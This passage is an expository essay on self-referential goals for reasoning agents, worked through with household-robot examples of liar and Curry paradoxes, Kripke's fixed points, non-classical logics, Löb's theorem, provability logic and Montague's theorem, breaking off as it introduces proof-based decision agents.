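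The limits cause more trouble when two agents have goals about each other. Kripke gives the example of John Dean, Nixon's lawyer, who says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, while Nixon says the same of Dean. Each means to include the other's remark. With fixed ranks, at most one of them can succeed, because a remark must rank higher than any remark it covers. Yet the facts often settle whether each remark is true. If Dean has made at least one other statement about Watergate that is true, Nixon's remark is false. Dean's is then true if everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is false, and false otherwise.

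Suppose a household has two robots. The kitchen robot has the goal "Every goal in the garden robot's log is satisfied", and the garden robot has the goal "Every goal in the kitchen robot's log is satisfied". Fixed ranks rule out this pair. Yet if the kitchen robot also has the goal of a clean kitchen floor, and the floor is dirty, both of these goals clearly fail. The garden robot's goal fails because of the floor, and the kitchen robot's goal fails because the garden robot's does. Kripke concluded that a statement's level should depend on the facts, and that speakers should not have to choose it in advance.

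Explaining the system also creates a problem, because the designer says things like "A goal is never satisfied at a rank below its own", which is about all ranks at once. If the robot can talk about all ranks too, it can state the goal "This goal is not satisfied at any rank". Suppose this goal has rank k. If what it requires is the case, the principle for k implies that the goal is satisfiedₖ, so what it requires is not the case. If what it requires is not the case, the goal is satisfied at some rank, and the principle for that rank implies that what it requires is the case. Philosophers call this a revenge paradox, meaning a new paradox built from the vocabulary of a proposed solution. The defender can avoid it only by denying the robot any way of talking about all the ranks, but then the robot cannot understand the designer's explanation.

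### Mentioning satisfaction only positively

Another restriction lets a goal refer to its own satisfaction or any other goal's, but only positively, meaning that the word "satisfied" may not occur under "not" or in an "if" clause. The satisfaction principle then covers only goals that obey this rule. The kitchen and garden robots can both keep their goals.

The rule works because satisfying more goals can never spoil a positive goal. One can therefore calculate which goals are satisfied by starting with an empty list and adding goals in rounds. Suppose the floor is clean and the log reads:

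1. The kitchen floor is clean.
2. The goal on line 1 is satisfied.
3. The goals on lines 1 and 2 are satisfied.
4. The goal on line 4 is satisfied.

The first round adds line 1 to the list, the second adds line 2, and the third adds line 3. The fourth adds nothing, so the calculation ends without adding line 4.

To see why this always works, let S be a set of goals and let F(S) be the set of goals whose requirements would be met if exactly the goals in S were satisfied. For positive goals, if S ⊆ S′ then F(S) ⊆ F(S′). (The sign ⊆ means "is contained in".) The empty set ∅ is contained in F(∅), and applying F to both sides again and again gives

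∅ ⊆ F(∅) ⊆ F(F(∅)) ⊆ …

In a log of n goals, this sequence can grow at most n times. When it stops, it has reached a set S\* with F(S\*) = S\*, so a goal belongs to S\* if and only if its requirement is met. This is the satisfaction principle, and it holds for every goal in the log while the logic remains classical. S\* is a fixed point of F, and it is the least one. If S is any other fixed point, then ∅ ⊆ S, so F(∅) ⊆ F(S) = S, and repeating this step for each later round gives S\* ⊆ S. With infinitely many sentences, the rounds may have to continue beyond every finite number, but the argument is much the same.

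Line 4 is the truth-teller goal. The set containing all four lines is also a fixed point, so line 4 can be counted as satisfied without contradiction. The least fixed point excludes both line 4 and "Every goal in this log is satisfied by midnight". It excludes the second goal even on a day when every other goal in the log is satisfied, and the householder might reasonably object to that. If the calculation instead starts with every goal on the list and removes those that fail, both goals remain. The facts about the house don't determine which method is right, so the designer has to choose one.

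The rule also excludes useful goals, for example "If the goal on line 5 is not satisfied by ten, call the householder". A designer can recover most of these by ranking the goals and allowing each one to mention lower-ranked goals in any way, but goals of its own rank only positively. The calculation then settles the goals one rank at a time. The combined rule still excludes loops that pass through a "not" or an "if" clause, such as those of Nixon and Dean or the nervous mother and her child, although the facts would sometimes settle them.

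The revenge objection applies here too. The robot can still state the liar goal, "This goal is not satisfied". The principle doesn't cover this goal and the calculation never puts it on the list, so it is not satisfied, which is what it requires. A defender can reply that "satisfied" is now a technical term, and that a goal can be unsatisfied in this sense even when its requirement is met. An opponent will then introduce the word "fulfilled" for any goal whose requirement is met, and ask about the goal "This goal is not fulfilled". Jerzak uses the same tactic for desires. If someone claims that the satisfaction principle has exceptions, he restates the paradox in terms of desires that are *seemingly* satisfied, where exceptions are harder to believe in.

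The only answer that keeps classical logic is to deny the robot a word that means "fulfilled" for all its goals. This limits what the robot can say, but it does not make the robot reason badly. A designer may find the limit easier to accept than a philosopher who wants to explain how people use such a word, since people do seem to have one.

### Kripke's two lists

Kripke's own theory allows "not" and "if" by keeping two lists, one of true sentences and one of false sentences. *The paradoxicality of Curry* (Scha 2025) sets out the construction in detail. Applied to goals, the construction starts with both lists empty. In each round, every goal whose requirement comes out true is added to the satisfied list, and every goal whose requirement comes out false to the unsatisfied list. "Not A" is true when A is false, and false when A is true. "A or B" is true when at least one of them is true,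 and false when both are false. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B". When these rules don't make a goal's requirement true or false, the goal stays off both lists for that round.

Neither list loses a goal, because a "not" only uses the other list, so the process must end, again at a least fixed point. Suppose the floor is clean and line 2 is the goal that line 1 is not satisfied. Line 2 then goes on the unsatisfied list in the second round. If line 3 is the goal that line 2 is not satisfied, line 3 goes on the satisfied list in the third round. The liar goal never goes on either list.

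One can also start with some goals already on the lists and reach other fixed points. Scha uses these to define two terms. A sentence is grounded if it has a truth value in every fixed point, and paradoxical if it has one in none. The truth-teller is neither, because it can consistently be put on either list at the start but never gets onto one by itself. The liar is paradoxical. Curry sentences are the subject of Scha's thesis, and they depend on P:

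- If P is true, the Curry sentence is true in every fixed point, because its second half is true.
- If P is false, the Curry sentence has no value in any fixed point. It could be true only if it were on the false list, and false only if it were on the true list.

So the robot's Curry goal on line 8 is satisfied if the stove is off and has no status if it is on.

The table compares the four forms of goal under the three treatments. In the column for ranks, the goals use "satisfied₀".

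| Goal | Ranks | Positive mentions only | Two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar goal | Satisfied₁ but not satisfied₀ | The principle does not cover it | On neither list in any fixed point |
| Truth-teller goal | Not satisfied | Not satisfied in the least fixed point | On neither list in the least fixed point, on either in others |
| Curry goal | Satisfied₁, whatever P is | The principle does not cover it | Satisfied if P is true, otherwise on neither list |
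| Provability goal | Depends on which proofs exist | Depends on which proofs exist | Depends on which proofs exist |

None of the restrictions affects the provability goal, because it mentions the word "satisfied" only inside a quoted sentence. Löb's theorem settles whether that sentence has a proof.

The two lists have their own revenge problem. Anyone who looks at the finished lists can see that the liar goal is not on the satisfied list, but the robot can't say so, because "The liar goal is not satisfied" has no status either. If the designer gives the robot the word "unsettled" for goals on neither list, the robot can state the goal "This goal is unsatisfied or unsettled". If this goal is satisfied, it is unsatisfied or unsettled. If it is unsatisfied or unsettled, its requirement is met, so it is satisfied.

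Gaifman (1992) deals with part of this problem by giving truth values to individual inscriptions of a sentence. Suppose lines 1 and 2 both read "The sentence on line 1 is not true". He gives the inscription on line 1 no truth value and counts the one on line 2 as true. A robot that worked this way could use line 2 to record that line 1 is not true, but it could no longer assume that a sentence keeps its truth value when copied to another line.

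### Weakening the logic

If a goal is on neither list, "the goal is satisfied" and the goal's requirement both lack a truth value. As Scha points out for truth, the biconditional joining them lacks one too, so the satisfaction principle is not true of such goals. Jerzak wants it to be true in every case. Following the philosopher Hartry Field, he sketches a solution that uses a conditional whose truth value does not depend only on the values of its two halves. This makes Mal's m ↔ ¬b and Ben's b ↔ m true even though m and b have no truth value, so it is indeterminate who gets what they want. Logicians call such logics paracomplete because they reject the law that every sentence is either true or has a true negation.

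The solution gives up conditional proof and the matching rule for "not", which lets one infer "not A" after deriving a contradiction from A. Both rules can fail when A is indeterminate. If A leads to a contradiction, A can't be true, but it may lack a truth value rather than be false. Without these rules, the argument about Mal and Ben stops at the inference that Mal's desire is not satisfied, and the Curry argument stops at step 4.

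Jerzak considers it an advantage that he can give up the same rules for the liar sentence and for desires, whereas a classical philosopher has to blame schema T for the first problem and the satisfaction principle for the second. Jerzak also thinks his view makes better sense of Mal, because Ben's change of heart can affect whether her desire is satisfied, but not what she desires. These are good reasons for people's desires. They have less force for written goals, where the satisfaction principle is hardly different from schema T and a designer can decide what "satisfied" means.

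Other philosophers stop the argument elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides their logics into groups according to the principle that each gives up.

| Type of logic | What it gives up | Where the Curry derivation stops | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly contraction-free | Counting a supposition used twice as one supposition | Step 3, where the argument uses its supposition twice | Zardini, Weir |
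| Weakly contraction-free | Conditional proof | Step 4 | Field, Nolan |
| Detachment-free | Modus ponens | Step 6 | Ripley, Beall (2015) |

In a strongly contraction-free logic, the robot has to count how many times it uses each supposition. It can still derive "the stove is off", but only from two copies of "the goal on line 8 is satisfied". Conditional proof removes one copy at a time, so the robot gets "If the goal on line 8 is satisfied, then, if it is satisfied, the stove is off". Line 8 requires a stronger statement with only one "if", so the robot cannot conclude that the goal is satisfied. Logicians call such a logic substructural because it changes how suppositions combine, not just the rules for a particular word. It also splits "and" into two words, and for one of them, A alone is not enough to derive "A and A".

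Defenders of weakly contraction-free logics sometimes appeal to impossible worlds. They hold that B follows from A if B is true in every possible world where A is true, but that the truth of "if A, then B" also depends on what happens in some impossible worlds. B can therefore follow from A even when the conditional is false.

Detachment-free logics look the strangest, since they let the robot derive both "If the goal on line 8 is satisfied, the stove is off" and "The goal on line 8 is satisfied" without concluding that the stove is off. David Ripley defends this by taking "B follows from A" to mean that it is incoherent to accept A and reject B. Even if it is also incoherent to reject A, a person may still reject B as long as she doesn't accept A. On this view, the robot need not take a position on whether that goal is satisfied, and it can keep denying that the stove is off.

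### Why many non-classical logics still fail

Paraconsistent logics change a rule for "not", but this does not block the Curry argument, which never uses "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that a Curry sentence yields P in any logic where A follows from A and the conditional obeys modus ponens and a form of contraction. Under this form of contraction, if "if A, then B" follows from A, then it holds outright. Several well-known paraconsistent logics keep both rules. Graham Priest, who holds that the liar sentence is both true and false, avoids the result by also giving up contraction for "if". He does not accept that Curry sentences are true.

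Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic copes with the simple Curry goal because its conditional does not obey the contraction rule. It fails on the longer goal with two "if" clauses because the doubled conditional does obey it. Write A ⇒ B for "if A, then, if A, then B", let a and b be the values of A and B, and let min stand for the smaller of two numbers. By the rule for Łukasiewicz's conditional, A ⇒ B has the value

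min(1, 2(1 − a) + b).

A ⇒ B has the value 1 when a is 0 or ½, and the value b when a is 1, so it is completely true whenever A is not. It therefore obeys both modus ponens and contraction, and the proof goes through with ⇒ in place of the original conditional. Adding finitely many more truth values doesn't help, because with the values 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, one can repeat the "if" clause k times. To show that a logic is safe, one has to check every conditional that its users could define, not just the official one.

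Even logics that pass this test face a revenge paradox about entailment. Suppose the robot can say that one claim entails another, meaning that the second follows from the first in the robot's own logic. It can then state the goal "That this goal is satisfied entails that the stove is off". Giving up conditional proof for "if" no longer seems to help, because deriving "the stove is off" from "this goal is satisfied" is all the robot needs to assert that the one entails the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this argument has led some philosophers to favour substructural logics, which either count suppositions or don't allow all inferences to be chained together. It also reports that Brian Porter, in a 2023 dissertation, constructed a version about inferences from one inference to another, which none of these logics resolves. Restall (2008), in *Curry's Revenge*, had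 already warned that Curry's paradox is very hard to avoid for anyone who wants a coherent account of meaning.

One reply is that an agent can talk about entailment only in stages, where each new word for entailment applies to sentences containing the earlier ones. This is Tarski's hierarchy again, and someone who accepts it for entailment has less reason to reject it for satisfaction.

### What weaker logic would cost a planner

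Planning depends heavily on conditional proof. A robot supposes that it mops at eleven, works out that the floor will be dry by noon, and concludes that if it mops at eleven, the floor will be dry by noon. Jerzak's logic doesn't always allow that last step, but it usually does. His conditional behaves like the classical one wherever every sentence is true or false, as in plans about floors, batteries and stoves. There the robot only needs to add one premise, such as "I mop at eleven or I don't", and reason by cases. If it mops, the floor will be dry, and if it doesn't, the "if" clause is false, so the conditional is true either way.

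Restricting the logic limits an agent more when its plans depend on whether goals are satisfied. Suppose the kitchen robot assumes that every goal in the garden robot's log is satisfied and derives that the gate is shut. It can't yet conclude "If every goal in that log is satisfied, the gate is shut", because the assumption might be indeterminate. Whether it is depends on what is in the garden robot's log, which may refer back to the kitchen robot's. Once the kitchen robot has established that the goals in that log are satisfied, it can infer that the gate is shut, but it can't use the conditional before then, for example to compare two plans by their results. It also can't reject a plan merely because assuming that the plan is carried out leads to a contradiction, unless it knows that this assumption is either true or false.

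A logic without detachment would be worse for a planner. A robot could establish both "If I turn the knob, the stove goes off" and "I turn the knob" and still need a further reason to believe that the stove goes off.

The classical restrictions also require a check, since the robot has to know whether the satisfaction principle covers a goal before applying the principle to it. The robot can find a goal's rank, or see whether it mentions satisfaction only positively, by reading that goal alone. This is easier than finding out whether a claim about satisfaction is determinate, which may require inspecting other logs and even the stove. But the robot loses some goals that would have done no harm.

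## Replacing satisfaction by proof: what Löb's theorem allows

A designer who doesn't want to restrict the goals or the logic could drop the word "satisfied" and have the robot's goals refer only to what it can prove. "Recharge once the goals on lines 1 to 6 are satisfied" becomes "Recharge once there is a proof of every goal on lines 1 to 6", where a proof of a goal is a proof of the sentence that states it. The new wording leaves out goals that are satisfied but that the robot can't prove, such as a clean floor in a room where it has no sensor, but the robot could not have acted on those facts anyway. It keeps classical logic and can state any goal about proof, including self-referential ones.

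On this view the paradox disappears, because whether a sentence has a proof in a fixed formal system depends only on which strings of symbols obey the system's rules. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* concludes that formal provability is much more precise than truth or knowledge, and that self-reference in provability has led to important theorems instead of paradoxes like the liar. That is right as long as the robot doesn't also assume that whatever it proves is true.

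### Löb's theorem

The proof uses the three conditions on a provability predicate: necessitation (if A is provable, so is □A), distribution (□(A → B) → (□A → □B)) and introspection (□A → □□A).

Suppose line 12 of the log reads, "If there is a proof of the goal on line 12, the stove is off." Write L for this goal and P for "the stove is off". L is a Curry goal with "is satisfied" replaced by "there is a proof of". Löb's theorem states that if the system proves □P → P, it proves P. The system proves every step of the derivation below.

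1. L ↔ (□L → P). (This is what line 12 requires.)
2. □(L → (□L → P)). (Necessitation, from the left-to-right half of step 1)
3. □L → □(□L → P). (Distribution, from step 2)
4. □L → (□□L → □P). (Distribution, from step 3)
5. □L → □□L. (Introspection)
6. □L → □P. (From steps 4 and 5)
7. □P → P. (The assumption of the theorem)
8. □L → P. (From steps 6 and 7)
9. L. (From steps 1 and 8)
10. □L. (Necessitation, from step 9)
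11. P. (Modus ponens, from steps 8 and 10)

Steps 1 to 6 hold for any P and need no assumption. They show that if line 12 has a proof, so does "the stove is off". Only step 7 links a proof that the stove is off to the stove being off.

By Löb's theorem, the robot can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P, so the conditional is of no use to it. This is surprising. If the system is sound, whatever it proves is true, so □P → P is true for every P, and one would expect the robot to be able to prove at least some of these conditionals before it knows whether P.

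### The premise that differs

In a 2021 essay for Inference, Graham Priest compares this proof with the Curry argument. Both begin with a self-referential conditional and use contraction and modus ponens. The table sets them side by side.

| | Curry argument | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | g ↔ (Sat(g) → P) | L ↔ (□L → P) |
| What follows from the goal's being satisfied, or provable | Sat(g) → (Sat(g) → P) | □L → (□L → □P) |
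| By contraction | Sat(g) → P | □L → □P |
| Removing the box from P | Not needed | □L → P, but only if the system proves □P → P |
| By the fixed point | g | L |
| By the satisfaction principle, or necessitation | Sat(g) | □L |
| By modus ponens | P | P |

The two arguments diverge in the second row. The satisfaction principle lets us infer what the goal requires from "the goal is satisfied". From "the goal is provable", the three conditions let us infer only "what the goal requires is provable", which is □P rather than P. Löb's theorem therefore has to assume □P → P, while the Curry argument needs no corresponding assumption because the satisfaction principle already supplies that step.

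### Gödel's second theorem

Let ⊥ stand for a falsehood such as 0 = 1. In classical logic, □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that the system never proves ⊥ and so is consistent. With ⊥ in place of P, Löb's theorem therefore states that a system that proves its own consistency also proves ⊥. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, long before Löb's paper. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) recommends Löb's theorem as another way to prove it.

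A consistent system that meets the three conditions cannot prove, of any sentence, that it has no proof of that sentence. This holds even for sentences it can disprove. Suppose the robot gets a sensor on the stove and proves that the stove is on. Let P be the sentence that the stove is off. If the robot could also prove ¬□P, that it will never prove P, it could derive □P → P. By Löb's theorem it would then prove P and contradict itself. The same reasoning applies to any other sentence.

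### The four goals in provability logic

One can carry out Löb's proof inside the system itself, which therefore proves

□(□A → A) → □A

for every A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this formula first appeared as a principle of modal logic in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which had nothing to do with arithmetic. Add it to classical logic, necessitation and distribution, and the result is the provability logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Introspection then follows, so GL doesn't need it as an axiom.

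In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL contains exactly the general laws about provability that can be written in this notation and proved in Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. The same holds for many other systems. A mechanical test can determine whether a formula belongs to GL, although no such test exists for arithmetic.

In GL, we can solve a self-referential goal much as we solve an equation in algebra, provided the goal is "modalized" in the letter that stands for it. This means that the letter occurs only inside the scope of a □, as in "There is no proof of this goal." Every such goal has a solution, which is an equivalent sentence without self-reference, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, credits this result to Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin, who found it independently. According to Arbital's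 *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, the theorem also covers goals that contain other letters, such as the P of a Curry goal, and several goals that refer to one another.

The table gives the solutions for the four goals, with "provable" in place of "satisfied".

| Goal | Version about proof | Equivalent sentence | Status in a sound system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar goal | g ↔ ¬□g | ¬□⊥, "the system is consistent" | True, but without a proof |
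| Truth-teller goal | g ↔ □g | 0 = 0 | Provable |
| Curry goal | g ↔ (□g → P) | □P → P | True, and provable only if P is |
| Provability goal | g ↔ □□g | 0 = 0 | Provable |

The **liar goal** g is met exactly when there is no proof of it, so g ↔ ¬□g. A system that proves ⊥ proves everything, so □⊥ → □g. Conversely, if g is provable, then so is ¬□g, because g implies it, and so is □g, by introspection. These contradict each other, so □g → □⊥. Therefore g is provable if and only if ⊥ is, which makes g equivalent to ¬□⊥. In a consistent system, the goal is met but the robot cannot prove that it is. This is not a contradiction, because a goal can be met without being provable.

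The original truth-teller goal could count as satisfied or as unsatisfied without contradiction, but if a goal g instead says that g is provable, the system can prove g. From g ↔ □g it gets □g → g, and Löb's theorem then gives g. Löb proved the theorem to answer Leon Henkin, who had asked in 1952 what one can say about a sentence that asserts its own provability. The robot can prove such a goal in a dozen lines without leaving its charger or changing anything in the house, so the goal is satisfied vacuously even though the proof is sound.

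The original provability goal, g ↔ □Sat(g), has the same outcome. None of the restrictions on the satisfaction principle excludes it, so the robot can prove Sat(g) ↔ □Sat(g), and therefore Sat(g) by Löb's theorem.

**The Curry goal.** Steps 1 to 6 of Löb's proof show that □g → □P. Conversely, P implies □g → P, which is what g requires, so □P → □g. Since g and P are provable under the same conditions, □g → P is equivalent to □P → P. The goal on line 12 therefore requires only that the stove be off if there is a proof that it is off. This is true in any sound system, whatever the knob's position, and it gives the robot no new information about the stove. This goal and a second one ending "the stove is on" can be met together.

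Loops lose their sting in the same way. Suppose the kitchen and garden robots reason in the same system. The kitchen robot's goal k is that there be no proof of the garden robot's goal, and the garden robot's goal b is that there be a proof of the kitchen robot's. These are Mal's and Ben's desires with boxes added:

k ↔ ¬□b and b ↔ □k.

GL gives the solution b ↔ □⊥ and k ↔ ¬□□⊥. In a sound system, the kitchen robot's goal is met and the garden robot's is not, but neither robot can prove either fact.

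The table's condition "in a sound system" is necessary. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) warns that one cannot infer that such a sentence is true merely because it has no proof. Suppose we add to a consistent system the false axiom "This system proves 0 = 1". The enlarged system is still consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. It refutes both "0 = 1" and "there is no proof of 0 = 1", so it proves that the two are equivalent. This makes 0 = 1 a fixed point of "there is no proof of this sentence" in the enlarged system, and it is false even though it has no proof there.

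### Choosing a provability predicate

The logician Georg Kreisel replied to Henkin in 1953, two years before Löb. According to Visser's *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* (2026), Kreisel said in effect that the answer depends on the provability predicate, and he constructed predicates that led to different answers.

A similar trick works in the log. Suppose line 14 reads, "The sentence on line 14 has a proof and is not the sentence on line 14." Its second half is false, so the robot can refute it. Now call a sentence "certified" if it has a proof and is not the sentence on line 14. A consistent system has no proof of line 14, so the certified sentences are exactly the provable ones. Line 14 amounts to "The sentence on line 14 is certified", so in this roundabout sense it asserts its own provability. The robot can refute it, whereas Löb's theorem makes the ordinary version provable.

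The word "certified" fails the distribution condition because, to prove that the condition holds, the system would have to rule out a proof of line 14, which would mean proving its own consistency. So two predicates can apply to exactly the same sentences and still give opposite results, depending on what the system can prove about each predicate.

Visser speculates that Löb's success led Kreisel to change his mind completely. Kreisel came to hold that a formula doesn't express provability unless the system can verify conditions like these. Visser disagrees, because the conditions also hold for predicates that have nothing to do with proof, such as "is identical to itself", and because he sees no reason why a formula should change its meaning in a weaker system. In one very weak arithmetic he discusses, the logic he can verify is still enough to prove that the liar-type fixed point is unique,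 but no longer enough to prove that it is equivalent to consistency. The answers in the table above therefore require a reasonably strong system as well as the right predicate.

Löb's theorem may not apply to a robot's verdicts, because the predicate "'met' stands beside this line" need not meet the theorem's conditions. A robot with limited time doesn't record every consequence of what it has recorded, so the distribution condition fails. Some version of the theorem holds for proofs of limited length, but the version proved above is about everything the system could ever prove.

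### Trusting one's own proofs

Suppose the designer wants the robot to be able to rely on its own proofs, and so adds every instance of the reflection principle, □P → P, as an axiom, where □ also covers proofs that use the new axioms. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves every P, which makes it trivial. Adding only □⊥ → ⊥ would have the same effect. If □ covers only proofs from the old axioms, and these are sound, the extended system is sound too, but the robot still has no assurance that proofs using the new axioms are reliable.

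Priest is not satisfied with this. He notes that on the usual account, schema T fails for some sentences, whereas every instance of □P → P is true and merely lacks a proof. Since "prove" means something like "establish", he thinks a good axiom system for arithmetic ought to prove them all. He points to arithmetics with a paraconsistent logic that prove all these instances, every arithmetical truth and some contradictions, without being trivial. Löb's proof doesn't work in these systems because modus ponens fails. When Priest wrote, nobody knew whether they prove Henkin's sentence.

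His argument relies on reading "prove" as "establish". Nobody can establish a falsehood, but a formal proof can end in one if an axiom is false. Giving up modus ponens would also leave a robot hardly able to plan.

The logician Raymond Smullyan applied these results to people who believe sentences rather than systems that prove them. In his puzzle book *Forever Undecided*, reasoners visit an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A reasoner of "type 4" is good at classical logic, and her beliefs meet the three conditions, with "she believes" in place of □. Suppose a native tells her, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, the stove is off," and she is confident that if she comes to believe the stove is off, it is.

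She can now reason that if she comes to believe he is a knight, she will believe what he said. She will also be aware that she believes he is a knight, so she will conclude that the stove is off. She is confident that if she concludes this, it is true. So if she ever believes he is a knight, the stove is off. That is what he said, so he is a knight. Now she believes he is a knight, and she concludes that the stove is off.

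If the stove is on, her confidence in herself has let a knave deceive her. A type 4 reasoner who can meet such natives, or form such sentences herself, must be what Smullyan called "modest", meaning that she believes "if I believe P, then P" only when she already believes P.

A modest reasoner can still have a weaker kind of self-trust. Smullyan calls a reasoner "stable" if, whenever she believes that she believes p, she does believe p. She can be stable without believing that she is. Every sound system is stable, since if it proves □p then p has a proof in the system. The system with the false axiom "This system proves 0 = 1" is not stable, because it is consistent and so does not prove 0 = 1.

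Stability matters when a native says, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If a type 4 reasoner believed him to be a knight, she would believe both that she believes it and that she doesn't. If she believed him to be a knave, she would believe that she will believe him to be a knight, and if she is stable, she would then believe that he is one. So if she is consistent and stable, she will never decide which he is. Similarly, a sound robot can neither prove nor refute the goal "There is no proof of this goal".

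### Montague's theorem

Löb's theorem uses three conditions. If the reflection principle is available for every sentence, triviality needs only necessitation. Richard Montague proved this in 1963 for predicates such as "is necessary". As Petzolt (2008), in *A Paradox Remains*, states the theorem, a theory is inconsistent if it contains a weak arithmetic known as Robinson's arithmetic and a predicate, here written N, with two properties:

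- Truth: the theory contains N(A) → A for every sentence A.
- Necessitation: if the theory proves A, it also proves N(A).

Arithmetic supplies a fixed point G with G ↔ ¬N(G). Truth gives N(G) → G, hence N(G) → ¬N(G), and so ¬N(G). This is equivalent to G, so the theory proves G. Necessitation then yields N(G), which contradicts ¬N(G).

Truth and necessitation correspond to the accuracy and recording principles for the robot's verdicts, so this is the general form of the argument from line 10. It applies however the robot describes its own conclusions, whether as "known", "certain" or "established". It does not apply to formal provability, which satisfies necessitation but not truth. Petzolt also warns against relying on a combination of two such predicates to avoid the problem, because many theories that combine them are inconsistent.

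Montague concluded that necessity should not be treated as a predicate. A predicate applies to a name of a sentence, as in "'The stove is off' is known". An operator applies to the sentence itself, as in "It is known that the stove is off". The diagonal lemma puts the name of a sentence into a blank, and an operator has no such blank. Grim (1993) quotes Montague's remark that, for operators, "perfectly natural model-theoretic interpretations may be found", and cites Hilary Putnam to the same effect. Grim calls this received view "at least seriously incomplete", because several authors had given consistent treatments of necessity and similar notions as predicates. In *Languages with Self Reference II*, Perlis also challenged the view. He argued that operators lose their apparent advantage once their language has its own means of self-reference, because they had avoided the paradox only by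 being unable to state it.

### Do the standard logics of knowledge and belief crash?

Computer scientists and game theorists mostly describe agents with operators. Ahrenbach (2024) argues in the preprint *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the standard logics of this kind are unsuitable for agents who can reason about themselves. The table compares these logics with GL and his replacements. All the logics in the table contain distribution and necessitation.

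| Logic | Meaning of □ | Truth: □p → p | Consistency: □p → ¬□¬p | Introspection: □p → □□p | Negative introspection: ¬□p → □¬□p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | Knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| S5 | Knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KD45 | Belief | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GL | Provability | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ahrenbach's logics | Knowledge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ahrenbach's logics | Belief | No | Yes | No | No |

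Ahrenbach argues that people can reason about sentences like "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", so a logic for people or similar machines must contain a sentence ψ with ψ ↔ (□ψ → P) for each P. Löb's theorem follows in any logic that has these "Löb sentences", distribution, necessitation and introspection. He says that such a logic "crashes" if it also contains truth or consistency. In S4 and S5, which contain truth, the assumption of Löb's theorem holds for every P, so the agent knows everything. In KD45, consistency requires that the agent not believe ⊥. By necessitation he believes that he doesn't believe ⊥, and by Löb's theorem he then believes ⊥, which contradicts consistency.

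His two repaired logics drop introspection for both knowledge and belief. They keep the principles that knowledge is true, that it entails belief and that beliefs are consistent. Each then adds a new principle connecting belief with knowledge:

- Reasonable Belief: a person believes p only if she doesn't believe that she doesn't know p.
- Supported Belief: a person believes p only if she doesn't know that she doesn't know p.

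Supported Belief is the weaker of the two, because knowledge entails belief. Ahrenbach avoids the stronger principle that an agent who believes p also believes that she knows p. That principle would reintroduce introspection, again because knowledge entails belief.

S4, S5 and KD45 are consistent as they stand, because operators alone create no Löb sentences. Ahrenbach's argument shows only that adding such sentences makes these logics inconsistent. To see that they are consistent without them, imagine an agent who knows exactly the truths. For this agent, "it is known that p" is equivalent to p, and every principle of S5 holds, as does every principle of KD45 if we read □ as "believes". A sentence equivalent to "This sentence is not known" would, for this agent, be equivalent to its own negation, so the language cannot contain one.

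He expects this objection and replies that researchers often add self-referential sentences themselves, in the form of common knowledge. It is common knowledge in a group that the gate is shut if the gate is shut, everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Writing C for "it is common knowledge that the gate is shut", one gets

C ↔ (the gate is shut, and everybody knows that C).

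C appears on both sides, but only positively, under "and" and "knows", so a solution always exists, for the same reason that positive goals always have one. In ψ ↔ (□ψ → P), ψ occurs in an "if" clause, where making more sentences true can make the whole conditional false. For an agent who knows exactly the truths, C can mean that the gate is shut, but the Löb sentence has no solution when P is false. Common knowledge therefore gives no reason to think that the standard logics already contain Löb sentences.

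Ahrenbach's other argument is better. An agent that can do arithmetic and can apply the word "known" to quoted sentences has Löb sentences, and for such an agent the principles of S4, S5 and KD45 do make reasoning trivial. But the repaired logics have the same problem, because they keep the principles of truth and necessitation for knowledge, and Montague's theorem needs nothing else. If "known" replaces "satisfied" in the goal on line 8, the Curry argument still goes through, with truth justifying step 2 and necessitation justifying step 5, where the conclusion no longer depends on a supposition. Removing introspection cannot stop the argument, which never uses it. Ahrenbach's proof of safety shows that introspection fails in certain possible-worlds models, but those models contain no Löb sentences. No model in which the truth principle holds throughout can contain a sentence that is equivalent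 at every world to "This sentence is not known".

Belief by itself does better, because an agent without introspection can have consistent beliefs that satisfy distribution and necessitation, with any amount of self-reference. Suppose that, at every hour, the agent believes exactly what was true an hour earlier. "The agent does not believe this sentence" then alternates between true and false from hour to hour. Distribution and consistency hold from the first hour on, because the truths of any one hour are consistent and closed under logic. Anything proved from these two principles is true at every hour from then on, so the agent believes it from the next hour on, as necessitation requires. A proof uses necessitation only finitely often, so its conclusion is true from some hour onwards, and no proof can end in a contradiction. Dropping introspection is therefore a workable repair for belief,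 though the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs lag behind.

For knowledge, a different principle has to be dropped. Ahrenbach considers dropping the truth axiom, which says that whatever is known is true, but leaves this option for later work. He thinks that without the axiom, a sentence's being false would no longer imply that it isn't known, which would contradict the whole history of Western thought. Formal provability suggests that this fear is exaggerated. In a sound system everything provable is true, although the system cannot prove this in general. Likewise, everything an agent knows could be true even if the agent's own logic lacks the truth axiom. Philosophers could still say that knowledge implies truth, but the agent could not make that general claim itself.

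## Whether a consistent agent can still be led to an arbitrary choice

An agent that chooses by comparing classical conditionals can pick the worse of two options even if its reasoning is consistent and it proves only true statements. The agent takes only one of the actions open to it, so a conditional about any other action has a false first half and is true regardless of its second half. For example, "If the robot climbs into the oven, it will win a prize" is true of every robot that stays out of the oven.

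### An agent that chooses by proof

Vladimir Slepnev described the standard agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). He imagines two programs with no random element. The world program computes a utility U, which is a number that measures how well things turn out. While doing so it runs the agent program, which returns an action A. The agent has the source code of both programs and searches, up to some length limit, for proofs of sentences of the form

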